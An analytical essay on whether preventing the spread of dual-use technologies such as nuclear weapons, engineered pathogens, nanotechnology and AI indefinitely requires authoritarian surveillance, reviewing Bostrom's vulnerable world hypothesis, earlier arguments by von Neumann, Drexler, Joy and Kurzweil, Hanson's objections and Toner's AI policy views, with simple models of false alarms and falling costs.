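# Long-term non-proliferation of dual-use technologies under democratic and authoritarian government

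## The question, the terms and the argument in outline

A dual-use technology has both valuable peaceful uses and seriously harmful ones. Since 1945, governments have tried to keep some of these technologies from spreading. How hard that is depends a great deal on what someone needs to build them. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. To enrich uranium during the Second World War, the United States built a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that employed some 12,000 people at its peak, covered forty-four acres under one roof and by 1945 drew nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. (*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes these figures from the nuclear scholar R. Scott Kemp.) A government that wants to stop others from making bombs can look for plants on that scale, and for the ore and machinery they need.

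In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently and anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. There would be no enrichment plant to find, and nearly every household would own the ingredients. Nobody has discovered a weapon this destructive that is so easy to make, but some real technologies may be moving in that direction. Bostrom worries about home biology tools that would let a person with basic training kill millions. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, worries about AI models that could help a novice hack a power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. She notes that AI capabilities that need a world-class computing cluster today often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

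Can a society indefinitely prevent people from developing such a technology for themselves? If so, must it give up democracy to do it? Many people who think about dangerous technology answer yes to the second question, some with regret and some as a reason to abandon prevention altogether. Their argument has several separable steps, but its terms need defining first because writers in this field use the same words for different things.

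### What the words mean

"Dual use" has at least two established meanings. Export law distinguishes civil from military uses. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, the European Union's summary of its own rules, lists nuclear materials, lasers, computers and navigation equipment among the dual-use goods that need a licence. Biologists tend to distinguish beneficial from harmful uses. Harris (2016), in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, cites the US National Academy of Sciences, which in 2004 contrasted legitimate use for human betterment with bioterrorism, and a University of Maryland group that also counted accidents. The biologists' distinction suits the present question better, because the one in export law leaves out terrorists and includes military uses that are not catastrophic, such as army lorries.

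Either way, the category is enormous. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree. One of their examples is a net for clearing debris from orbit, which looks a lot like a weapon for taking down satellites.

A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of the economy, such as electricity or computing. Many dual-use technologies are not general-purpose. Vaynman and Volpe class nuclear technology as "niche", in contrast to "ubiquitous" technologies such as ships, because it has a few important uses and is absent from most workplaces. A ban affects nearly everybody if the technology is general-purpose, but mainly inconveniences one industry if it is niche.

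Non-proliferation means keeping a capability from spreading beyond those who already have it, or keeping anyone from acquiring it. The standard example is the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, under which states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states and every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. Relinquishment goes further, requiring everyone to give up a line of technology, including the leaders. Bostrom would like researchers not to pursue laser isotope separation, a method that might enrich uranium with less energy and a smaller plant. An agreement by every country to drop the method would be relinquishment. South Africa's decision to dismantle its own bombs does not count as relinquishment, because other countries kept theirs.

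Independent development means building a capability oneself rather than buying it, stealing it or receiving it as a gift. Italy and Sweden both independently developed the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium, but neither went on to make a nuclear weapon.

Indefinite prevention has no planned end date. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became an example only in 1995, when a conference scheduled for twenty-five years after it took effect chose to extend it indefinitely rather than for a further fixed period. A member may still leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The alternative is delay, in which a government expects a capability to arrive but wants it to arrive later. Holding back the open release of a new AI model for a year or two would be an example.

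### Four aims that go under one name

Stopping the spread of a technology can mean preventing its transfer, theft, independent development or misuse. A policy that is effective against one of these may do nothing to prevent the others.

Transfer needs a willing supplier, so rules against it constrain those who already have the technology. In Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. The EU's export licences apply the same principle to a much longer list of goods.

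Dual-use technology can spread through theft if its owner is careless. In the best-known nuclear case, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European nuclear fuel consortium. Rules on what Urenco could sell would not have prevented this, because Urenco was not selling the plans. Locks, staff vetting and computer security protect against theft.

To prevent independent development, a government has to stop people from making something themselves, using their own knowledge. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also covers this, since states without nuclear weapons promise in Article II not to manufacture them. In Article III they accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that nuclear material in peaceful use does not go into bombs.

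Stopping misuse is different again, since people may keep the technology and the authorities try to block only the harmful act. Article IV of the treaty protects every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy, so the whole nuclear system depends on telling peaceful uses from harmful ones. Bostrom offers a biological example in which a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, and nobody else would need a synthesis machine.

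The confusion is easy to find in current writing on AI. Toner summarises a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang for what they call nonproliferation. They would track advanced chips, guard the trained weights of dangerous models (the numbers that make up a finished model), and build in safeguards to stop models from assisting attacks. Guarding weights protects against theft and the safeguards protect against misuse, so only chip tracking does much to hinder a group that sets out to train its own model.

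### Why independent development is the hardest to stop

A government can license those who sell a technology, inspect how its owners secure it, and punish either for carelessness. A group that builds the technology from scratch has no supplier for the government to pressure, and it may be working in a country where that government has no authority. The government can then only try to control the materials, the people and the ideas.

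Ideas are a poor target for control. *The "Franck Report"* (1945), written by a group of Manhattan Project scientists in June, before the first nuclear test, argued that the United States could not stay safe by keeping its discoveries secret. The fundamental facts were common knowledge, it said, and Russian scientists knew enough to retrace the American steps within a few years, however well the Americans hid them. It also rejected buying up the world's uranium, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and would surely find some of its own. The scientists guessed that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Spies helped, but Bostrom repeats an estimate that Soviet scientists would have needed another year or two without them.

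Secrecy is also difficult because persuading people to keep a secret can require telling them what it is. Bostrom's example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and tried to persuade colleagues not to publish on it. To explain the danger, he had to reveal the idea. Even if he had succeeded and nobody had ever leaked it, someone else would still have had the same idea, since the published physics was open to everyone. Using a technology also reveals that it works. The Franck group argued that without an American demonstration, other nations would enter the race reluctantly, without knowing for certain that a bomb would work.

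Export controls fail for a related reason. They govern what crosses a border, and a capable country may not need to import anything. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Kemp studied centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly all states could build the basic 1960s machine without foreign help or materials that exporters could withhold. Kemp told MIT News in *3 Questions* (2014) that the real obstacle is now the ability to run a research programme, which Libya seems to have lacked.

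Building a centrifuge from scratch can even be faster than working from stolen plans. Khan's plans were incomplete and lacked the designers' unwritten know-how. Alexander Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (2025), cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its eventual centrifuge, while countries that developed a simpler machine by themselves took an average of two. Stopping every theft and illicit sale would still have left this faster route open.

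### Kinds of government

The argument about prevention is also about political systems, so these need definitions too. The Varieties of Democracy project at the University of Gothenburg distinguishes two levels of democracy (Nord, Altman and colleagues, *Democracy Report 2026*). An electoral democracy has free, fair and recurring elections with universal suffrage, parties that can form and compete freely, and elected officials who really hold power. A liberal democracy also has a legislature and courts that check the executive, and it protects equal civil liberties by law. Our World in Data (2026) describes citizens of a liberal democracy as having individual and minority rights in addition to the vote.

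The difference matters here because a permanent system of control could damage the liberal part of democracy, through searches, secrecy and limits on speech, while elections continued as before. The country would still be a democracy in some sense, but its citizens might feel they had lost much of what they valued in it.

An authoritarian regime is a government that citizens cannot remove through free elections. Nord and colleagues, who call such regimes autocracies, counted 92 of them and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. In some authoritarian regimes, a ruling party or a council of officers can restrain the leader. In a personalist dictatorship, one leader dominates the party, army and state. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), Geddes, Wright and Frantz define this type by whether one man has discretion over both policy and personnel. Libya under Qaddafi is a typical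 case. Anyone who proposes authoritarian control as a remedy should say which kind of regime would run it.

A democracy can adopt authoritarian measures too, meaning coercive powers that officials use without effective legal limits, public accountability or means of challenge.

### The argument

With the terms in place, the case that indefinite prevention needs authoritarian control runs as follows.

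1. Development of the technology by almost any actor would be catastrophic.
2. The means of developing it become cheaper and more common.
3. Prevention must therefore reach ever more people, materials and ideas.
4. Control of that extent, without an end date, is incompatible with democratic institutions.

Therefore indefinite prevention requires authoritarian control.

The catastrophe could happen in at least two ways. The work itself might be dangerous, so that a well-meaning laboratory causes a disaster by accident. Or the finished technology might be safe with most people but disastrous with the few who would cause mass destruction whatever the penalty, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual". If one such person is enough, and nobody can tell in advance who it will be, a government has to treat every developer as a possible source of disaster. In either case a single failure of prevention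 could be enough to cause the catastrophe, so the argument calls for control that is nearly perfect as well as wide.

The claim that costs fall is a generalisation from the history of technology. Robert Rosner, in the preface to Harris's volume, writes that "what is high precision today is run-of-the-mill tomorrow", and points out that any budget laptop now far outperforms the computers of the Manhattan Project. If any single success is dangerous, inspection has to cover more people as costs fall. While only a few governments can build the technology, inspectors can watch a few sites. Later they have to watch companies, then university departments, and eventually perhaps private homes. Bostrom's vulnerable world, in which only near-universal surveillance would prevent disaster, is the extreme case.

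Up to this point the argument is about technology and policing. The next step is the political claim that control on such a scale, without an end date, is incompatible with democracy. The missing end date matters because democracies have taken on sweeping powers in wartime and given them up afterwards. Those who make the argument can accept this and reply that if the danger never passes, there is never an occasion to give the powers up.

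The weaker reading of the conclusion is that a state must use authoritarian measures, though it may still hold elections. The stronger reading is that it must become an authoritarian regime. To establish the stronger reading from the weaker, one would also need to show that authoritarian powers, held for long enough, end up disabling the elections, courts and newspapers that might have taken them away.

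Toner describes a closely related argument that she hears in AI safety circles. According to this argument, advanced AI will make massively harmful attacks easier, enough people want to carry them out, society cannot reliably stop them, and even one could be catastrophic, so the only answer is strict nonproliferation. Toner accepts the premises but rejects the conclusion, because she thinks such a regime, if anyone implemented it seriously, would be "both ineffective and freedom-damaging".

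Those are two separate charges, and the numbered argument bears on only one of them. Its conclusion is that authoritarian control is *necessary*, meaning that indefinite prevention fails without it. The four premises do not imply that authoritarian control is *sufficient*, meaning that a state which adopted it would succeed. The choice is between freedom and safety only if both claims are true, but people often assume the second once they have granted the first. If control is necessary but not sufficient, a country could give up its liberties and still have the catastrophe. If control is not necessary, a democracy has some way of preventing the technology that the argument leaves out.

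Bostrom holds that preventive policing based on universal surveillance, together with effective global governance, would be enough to stabilise most of the vulnerabilities he describes. He does not judge whether the benefits would outweigh the harms. Global governance matters because a regime that watches all its own citizens still cannot control a laboratory in a neighbouring country. Authoritarian control could therefore succeed only if it covered every country where someone could do the work, or if one government were strong enough to compel the others.

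## The argument that lasting prevention needs total surveillance

The argument is older than Bostrom's paper, and most of the people who developed it opposed prevention. They reasoned that a ban could last only under a vast system of control, and concluded that nobody should attempt a ban. Bostrom reasons similarly but treats this as a consideration in favour of such a system, though not a decisive one.

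### Banning one technology at a time

In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), the mathematician John von Neumann tried to foresee the dangers of the next twenty-five years. He expected nuclear energy, automation and deliberate climate control to be both very useful and very dangerous. For example, spreading a thin layer of coloured matter over an ice field would stop it reflecting sunlight and warm the region. Anyone who knew enough to do this to help farmers would also know how to use the climate as a weapon.

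Von Neumann rejected banning the worst inventions one by one. He thought the parts of science and technology depend on each other so heavily that, in the long run, only an end to all technological progress would suppress any of them. Governments had worked hard to keep military science secret and separate from open science, he noted, but the separation lasted perhaps five years. A lead of a few years may be enough to make a military secret worthwhile, but a ban on a dangerous technology has to last. A country that breaks the ban also gains an advantage over those that comply, so the ban would need worldwide enforcement. Von Neumann did not think this would solve the problem, because by the time an authority strong enough to enforce the ban existed, countries would already have settled the conflicts that made the technology so dangerous. He put his hopes instead in "a long sequence of small,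 correct decisions".

The claim that everything depends on everything else is too strong, because governments agreed in 1972 to give up biological weapons and still continued biological research. But a ban on a weapon leaves the underlying knowledge and equipment in place. Von Neumann was writing about bans on invention, and his argument is stronger against those.

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler addressed almost exactly the question of whether anyone can prevent independent development indefinitely. He wrote about the assembler, a hypothetical machine that would build things molecule by molecule, including copies of itself. He feared that an assembler designed badly or maliciously could spread through the natural world like a disease.

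Drexler had several ideas for slowing the spread of assemblers. Whoever built the first ones could give everybody limited versions that made only approved products. Researchers could use sealed laboratories the size of a thumb, which would incinerate their contents if anyone tried to break in. The builders could also destroy the records of how they had started. Most people would then have little reason to develop the technology from scratch, but Drexler thought that some would do it anyway because they wanted power. Only "detailed, universal policing on a totalitarian scale" could stop them indefinitely. He called this a cure about as dangerous as the disease if anything like a modern government ran it. He also doubted that people would stay perfectly vigilant forever, so even total policing might fail.

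He also considered milder options. A popular movement can stop research only in countries where the people hold power, so if it succeeded, a more repressive state would take the lead. A worldwide treaty would need a clear line between permitted and forbidden work. Nuclear weapons have one because they require particular isotopes of rare metals, but ordinary biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, each with medical or commercial benefits. Inspectors would also struggle to find a microscopic machine or a program in a hacker's basement. The remaining option is conquest, in which one power would occupy all its rivals, including those with nuclear weapons, and would then have to refrain from using the technology it had forbidden to everyone else.

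Drexler preferred to build defences, which he imagined as a kind of artificial immune system. This plan also has a problem with concentrated power, because he expected the leading developer to gain a temporary but overwhelming military advantage, and probably to use it to keep opponents from catching up. He thought democratic institutions could cope, since democracies can already devastate continents and imprison their citizens but remain fairly tame. If that argument justifies trusting them with assemblers, it also gives some reason to trust them with policing.

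### Joy's proposal and the replies to it

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, revived the issue in a magazine essay, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He was worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, chiefly because their products, unlike a bomb, might copy themselves. He also thought that individuals would need only knowledge to use these technologies, not large facilities or rare materials. He dismissed Drexler's defences as likely to be dangerous themselves, since an artificial immune system might attack the living things it was meant to protect. He saw relinquishment as the only realistic choice, and this included limiting "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

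Joy's model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. The United States had realised that such weapons take great effort to create but are easy for others to copy, so developing them would make the country less secure. He wanted similar verification, "but on an unprecedented scale", in company laboratories and on computer networks. This was an odd model, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Joy conceded that the comparison was imperfect, because military programmes had produced the weapons of the twentieth century, while companies were developing the new technologies for sale. That would make forbidden work much harder to tell from legitimate work.

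He expected people to resist the loss of privacy and freedom, but he did not ask for a police state. He hoped scientists would adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it, even at great personal sacrifice.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, shared Joy's fears and had helped to cause them. But he objected that nobody could close down nanotechnology, because it results from a general trend towards smaller components, which many unconnected projects pursue for different reasons. Three years later he told a committee of the US House of Representatives that giving up nanotechnology would mean giving up essentially all technology, and that this would take a "Brave New World totalitarian scenario" (*Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003)).

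Kurzweil also predicted that a broad ban would push the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have it to themselves. The two predictions are consistent if they apply to different governments. An ordinary government that banned a whole field would create an underground, and perhaps only a totalitarian one could then eliminate it. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), an essay by a founder of the Extropy Institute, a think tank enthusiastic about new technology, is more pessimistic. It asserts that relinquishment would bring authoritarian control and still fail, but it gives reasons only for the failure. It argues that six billion people would never agree to forgo such benefits, and that governments had not managed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect.

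Kurzweil did support some limits, such as a rule against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment, and a design in which replicating machines must fetch their instructions from a secure central server. He also accepted computer-assisted surveillance by the police. Joy and Kurzweil therefore disagreed more about how much research to forbid than about whether the authorities should watch people.

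Ralph Merkle, the nanotechnologist who proposed the server design, was harsher in a magazine interview in June 2000. According to the Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM*, he said that a relinquishment that is less than completely effective "is not effective at all". He argued that if it is 99.99 per cent effective, the 0.01 per cent who ignore it will be the ones who develop the technology.

This seems right about who would end up with the technology, but it does not account for how long they would take. If 100,000 researchers work in a field and 99.99 per cent of them obey a ban, the ten who carry on will have no open journals, no regular suppliers and probably not much money. They may never finish work that needs a factory, but they will finish work that needs only a laboratory bench and a few months. Merkle's conclusion therefore holds only for technologies that are already cheap or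 will become so.

The number of groups able to do the work also matters. Bostrom points out that when many actors each have some independent chance of taking a step, the chance that at least one takes it approaches certainty as their number grows. If *n* laboratories each have a probability *p* of breaking a ban, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a thousand laboratories that each have a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking the ban, the chance of at least one violation is 63 per cent.

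### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided drawing a black ball by luck, and that a technology cannot be uninvented once it is discovered.

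Bostrom's story about bombs made from a battery, metal and glass describes what might happen after the discovery of a black-ball technology. If Szilard and Einstein convinced the US government of the danger and it banned nuclear physics, universities would have to close their physics departments without telling anyone the real reason. Physicists with free time would try to guess the secret, some would succeed, and a few of those would tell their colleagues to show off.

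The government could try to remove the bomb's ingredients instead, but civilisation cannot do without metal. The police could confiscate window panes, but broken glass would lie around for years, and people would hide batteries before anyone came to collect them. Meanwhile, extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. In Bostrom's optimistic version, the state executes people on the spot for possessing forbidden materials, pays informants and frequently raids private homes. In his pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build another bomb, though the survivors still remember how it works.

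Bostrom argues that the world is exposed to such a discovery because it is in a "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Countries also cannot reliably solve global problems when vital security interests are at stake. Human motives vary so widely that some people are always in the apocalyptic residual.

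The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

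The definition thus includes the need to leave the semi-anarchic condition. If the hypothesis is true and technology keeps advancing, the only ways to leave that condition are much better policing, much better global governance or a change in human motives. People can reasonably dispute the hypothesis itself. Bostrom calls its truth an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

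He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability, and surveillance is a central remedy for only one of them.

| Bostrom's example | What goes wrong | Whether surveillance helps |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction, and a few of them want to | It is the main remedy |
| Safe first strike | Powerful states have strong incentives to use a devastating weapon | Not much, and it may make war more likely |
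| Worse global warming | A great many people each do a little profitable damage | Usually unnecessary, since the authorities can punish polluters afterwards |
| Surprising strangelets | Well-meaning people set off a disaster that nobody foresaw | Hardly, because nobody knows what to look for |

Strangelets are hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into a different form, and a physics experiment that produced them could accidentally destroy the planet. Physicists consider this extraordinarily unlikely, but they have made serious mistakes before. Before the American Castle Bravo test in 1954, they calculated that the bomb would yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in it would not contribute, an error that more surveillance would not have corrected. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese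 fishing boat.

Even where individuals are the danger, the risk depends on how destructive a weapon is as well as how easy it is to make and use. Bostrom imagines a weapon that five semi-skilled people could make in a year. If it were a bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive and the world might not count as vulnerable. But civilisation would probably last only a few years without far better policing if the weapon were a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release.

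### Why Bostrom thinks milder measures fall short

Giving up new technology in general would require inventive activity to stop almost everywhere. Bostrom considers this unrealistic, and thinks the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does support slowing particular dangerous lines of work while speeding up protective ones. Even a month's delay could be valuable if it gave people time to prepare a defence. But delay alone would not remove a lasting danger, such as a weapon against which no good defence is possible.

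Censorship cannot prevent rediscovery, and it can provoke people into publishing. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* decided to publish secrets of the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. The article's author argued that secrecy let the nuclear establishment operate without scrutiny. When scientists later debated whether to withhold some research on avian flu, the controversy may have drawn more attention to the results than ordinary publication would have. Bostrom adds the fair caution that a really successful act of suppression might leave no public record.

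Deterrence cannot stop the apocalyptic residual, even if capture is certain, and restricting materials is useless once they are in every home.

Another approach is to reduce the number of people who want to cause mass destruction. Bostrom estimates that halving this number would lower the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. The estimate is low because it is so uncertain whether devastating civilisation would take thousands of attackers, hundreds or one. Suppose that there are 8,000 potential attackers and that each tenfold range below this number is equally likely to contain the number required. Halving the total to 4,000 saves civilisation only if the number required lies between 4,000 and 8,000, which has a probability of about 8 per cent (log 2 divided by log 8,000).

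With these options set aside, Bostrom is left with preventive policing and global governance. He compares a country that declined to watch its citizens, perhaps out of respect for their constitutional right to privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. He also says his argument would allow a single superpower to impose the necessary measures on everyone else. The argument requires effective control, whether or not that control is legitimate.

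### The High-tech Panopticon

To illustrate intensive policing, Bostrom describes a system in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. (The Orwellian name is deliberate.) The tag has cameras and microphones pointing in several directions and continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. AI software classifies the wearer's activity and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a monitoring station, where an officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own. Encrypted messages give no protection, since the authorities can watch people type. The software blurs intimate body parts and hides identities until an investigation requires them, and both software and human supervisors monitor the officers.

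Bostrom says that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For 8 billion people that is $1.12 trillion a year, which is under 1 per cent only if world GDP is above $112 trillion. In 2019, when he published the paper, world GDP was a little under $90 trillion at market exchange rates, and covering that year's slightly smaller population would have cost about 1.2 per cent of it. At purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, world GDP was roughly $135 trillion and the cost about 0.8 per cent. Growth and inflation have since brought the market-rate figure close to 1 per cent. Purchasing-power parity is a sensible measure for local salaries, but not for cameras and chips that countries buy at world prices.

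The world could afford this on either measure. The $140 figure is doubtful, though, because Bostrom gives no breakdown and offers it only as a price that the system might reach. It would pay for little human monitoring, since one officer's salary of $14,000 would use up the entire budget for a hundred people. Software would have to do nearly all of the monitoring, so the system would work only as well as the software could identify threats.

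### False alarms

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. A surveillance system that missed 0.1 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of everybody else would be extremely accurate for one that judges what people intend to do. It would catch 7,992 plotters and miss 8, but it would also flag about 8 million innocent people. A flagged person would therefore still be 99.9 per cent likely to be innocent.

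Bostrom thinks that after easily made bombs had destroyed a few great cities, people would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. The system in this example would lock up ten times as many. To reach a ratio of a hundred to one, it would have to cut its false alarms to 0.01 per cent of the population, and 800,000 innocent people would still go to prison. If plotters are rarer than one in a million, the ratio is worse.

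Whether this matters depends on what happens to the people flagged. In the High-tech Panopticon, an officer first looks at the video. If the system flagged 8 million people a day, the average person would be flagged once every three years or slightly more often. At five minutes per case, about 83,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could review them all, which is a small workforce for a world government. Bostrom also suggests gentler responses than prison, such as making only people on a watch list wear the tags, or denying suspects access to dangerous materials.

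A second check would also help. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, it would reduce the number of innocent suspects from 8 million to about 8,000, but it would wrongly clear 8 more plotters, for a total of 16. In practice the mistakes would not be independent, because a microbiologist whose ordinary work looks alarming to the software may well look alarming to the officer too.

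The missed plotters are the more serious difficulty for Bostrom. Civilisation might survive the loss of eight cities if each plotter could destroy only one, but even one missed plotter would be too many if each could release a pathogen that kills billions. The system would have to miss fewer than one plotter in 8,000 to bring the expected number missed below one, and it would have to do much better than that for anyone to feel safe. Lowering the threshold for suspicion would catch more plotters but also produce more false alarms.

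Bostrom thinks a state that made full use of existing technology could deal with a "considerable chunk" of the cases in which individuals are the danger, but he does not claim it could deal with all of them. He says success depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether they look different from permitted activities. A camera might easily recognise someone assembling a battery, a sheet of glass and a piece of metal in a particular way. Dangerous work with culture dishes might be harder to spot because one dish looks much like another.

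### Building the system in advance

Bostrom argues that there may be no time to build a worldwide surveillance system after a black ball appears. A leading laboratory could publish a result one week, and a blogger could explain the next week how anybody might use it to kill millions. The system would take many years to build, so it would have to exist already.

He suggests building the system and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this creates the means for what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", and quotes the writer Julian Sanchez on the danger. Sanchez imagines a government that puts cameras in every home but turns them on only with a warrant. Even if the government obeyed the law scrupulously for years, the cameras would still be there when worse people came to power.

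Bostrom responds by proposing a system that needs permission from several independent bodies to operate and shows each official only what that official needs. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a cruder one begun in panic. Both points are reasonable, but neither is evidence that such a design would survive a determined government, a question Bostrom leaves for further work.

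### Objections

In November 2018, the economist Robin Hanson responded to a draft of the paper in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson complained that Bostrom had looked for new benefits of stronger government without looking equally hard for new harms. Bostrom had left out the harms because, he said, they were already well known. Hanson thought a study of the distant future should look for unfamiliar harms too.

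The published paper does mention some harms. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and leave unpopular minorities nowhere to hide, and a world government that fell under the influence of a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. Bostrom set out to identify one consideration and expressly declined to judge the overall balance, which is a good defence of the paper. But anyone who wants to use the paper to support an actual surveillance programme would have to judge that balance themselves.

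Hanson also borrowed the legal maxim that extreme cases make bad law. It is hard to compare an unlikely catastrophe that strong government would prevent with an unlikely one that it would cause, such as permanent totalitarian rule. Bostrom's best reply is that there are options short of total surveillance. He recommends starting with limited measures in the fields where black balls seem most likely, such as tracking key biological materials, checking the backgrounds of people in certain laboratories, and requiring suppliers to know their customers. These measures are useful even if the hypothesis is false, but he warns that they might protect people only for a while and against only some dangers.

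The most damaging objection to the argument as a whole is that Hanson had yet to see a data series showing that technology is making it easier for small groups to do enormous harm, as many people say it is. He had seen none for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or computer hacking. He also cited the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than a person working alone two thousand years ago, and the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of the deadliness of weapons through history. The index rose extremely fast up to the hydrogen bomb, but per dollar a nuclear weapon was about as deadly as an AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

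A reader of the post answered that thieves do not pay what a weapon cost to develop. That is a good reason to guard existing weapons, but it does not apply to people who build their own, for whom the cost is the main obstacle. Bostrom's better answer is that a black ball might arrive without any preceding trend. Nobody could have predicted nuclear fission from a graph drawn in 1932. But his argument then relies only on the possibility of such a discovery. A government considering permanent surveillance of its whole population would want to know whether the means of mass destruction really are becoming cheaper, and how quickly.

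## Falling costs and the widening reach of control

The argument for authoritarian control assumes that costs fall and that prevention must therefore reach more and more people. Hanson's complaint about missing data is relevant to both premises. Good data now exist for AI, but they track the cost of general ability, not the cost of causing harm. The record for other technologies is mixed, and uranium enrichment has hardly become cheaper in thirty years.

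### Two kinds of target

How much falling costs matter depends on what a government wants to prevent. Toner distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A frontier target, such as limiting how many countries can compete at the top of AI research, concerns only the most advanced and costly systems of the day. These systems need enormous computing clusters, some with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Even if older methods become cheap, the best current model remains expensive, so a government can keep watching a small number of companies.

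A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability that a government wants to keep from spreading, however cheap it becomes. Toner includes AI that helps with biological weapons or power-grid attacks, because it is just as dangerous when it runs on a laptop. A policy that suits one kind of target can be useless for the other. She thinks export controls on chips could realistically reduce the number of world-class clusters, but could never stop somebody from stacking eight chips in a basement.

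Toner illustrates what happens to a fixed-capability target by imagining that engineers keep finding ways to build a small nuclear weapon with less uranium and less enrichment. At first, inspectors only have to track large stocks of uranium and a few advanced plants. Eventually the traces of uranium in ordinary soil are enough to make a bomb, so inspectors have to scrutinize anyone with a big plot of land. Inspections become more invasive but less effective, because there is so much more to inspect. Unlike Bostrom's bomb made of metal and glass, which arrives all at once, Toner's gets slightly easier to make every year. Toner adds that nuclear technology has fortunately not developed this way, but argues that AI has.

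Some people reply that only the frontier matters, even for misuse, because defenders with the newest models can beat attackers with older ones. Toner accepts this for some cases. The argument is most plausible for software, where a newer model might find and repair the flaws that an older one would exploit. It is less plausible for disease, since even if a model designs a vaccine, people still have to manufacture and administer it.

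### A simple model

Suppose that the first group to develop a capability spends *C*<sub>0</sub>, and that the cost of matching it then falls by a constant factor *g* each year. After *t* years the cost is

*C*(*t*) = *C*<sub>0</sub> / *g*<sup>*t*</sup>

If the first cost is $100 million and *g* is 6, the cost after five years is $100 million divided by 7,776, or about $12,900.

The number of groups that can afford this depends on how research budgets are distributed. Among companies, there are very roughly ten times as many firms for every tenfold drop in size. If research budgets follow the same pattern, the number of groups able to pay rises by the same factor as the cost falls. The table assumes that 50 groups can afford the original project.

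| Years after first development | Cost | Groups that can afford it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 50 |
| 1 | $16.7 million | 300 |
| 2 | $2.8 million | 1,800 |
| 3 | $463,000 | 10,800 |
| 4 | $77,200 | 64,800 |
| 5 | $12,900 | 388,800 |

The starting figure of 50 is invented, but the growth does not depend on it. Nearly all of these groups would be harmless, but if one in a million would use the capability for mass destruction, the chance that at least one such group can afford it rises from 0.005 per cent at the start to about 32 per cent after five years.

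A high initial cost delays the spread of a capability surprisingly little. If costs fall sixfold each year (*g* = 6), a capability that first cost $1 billion reaches any given price only about fifteen months later than one that first cost $100 million. The rate of decline matters much more. The cost of a $100 million capability falls to $10,000 in just over five years at *g* = 6, but takes more than thirteen years at *g* = 2.

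### How fast AI becomes cheaper

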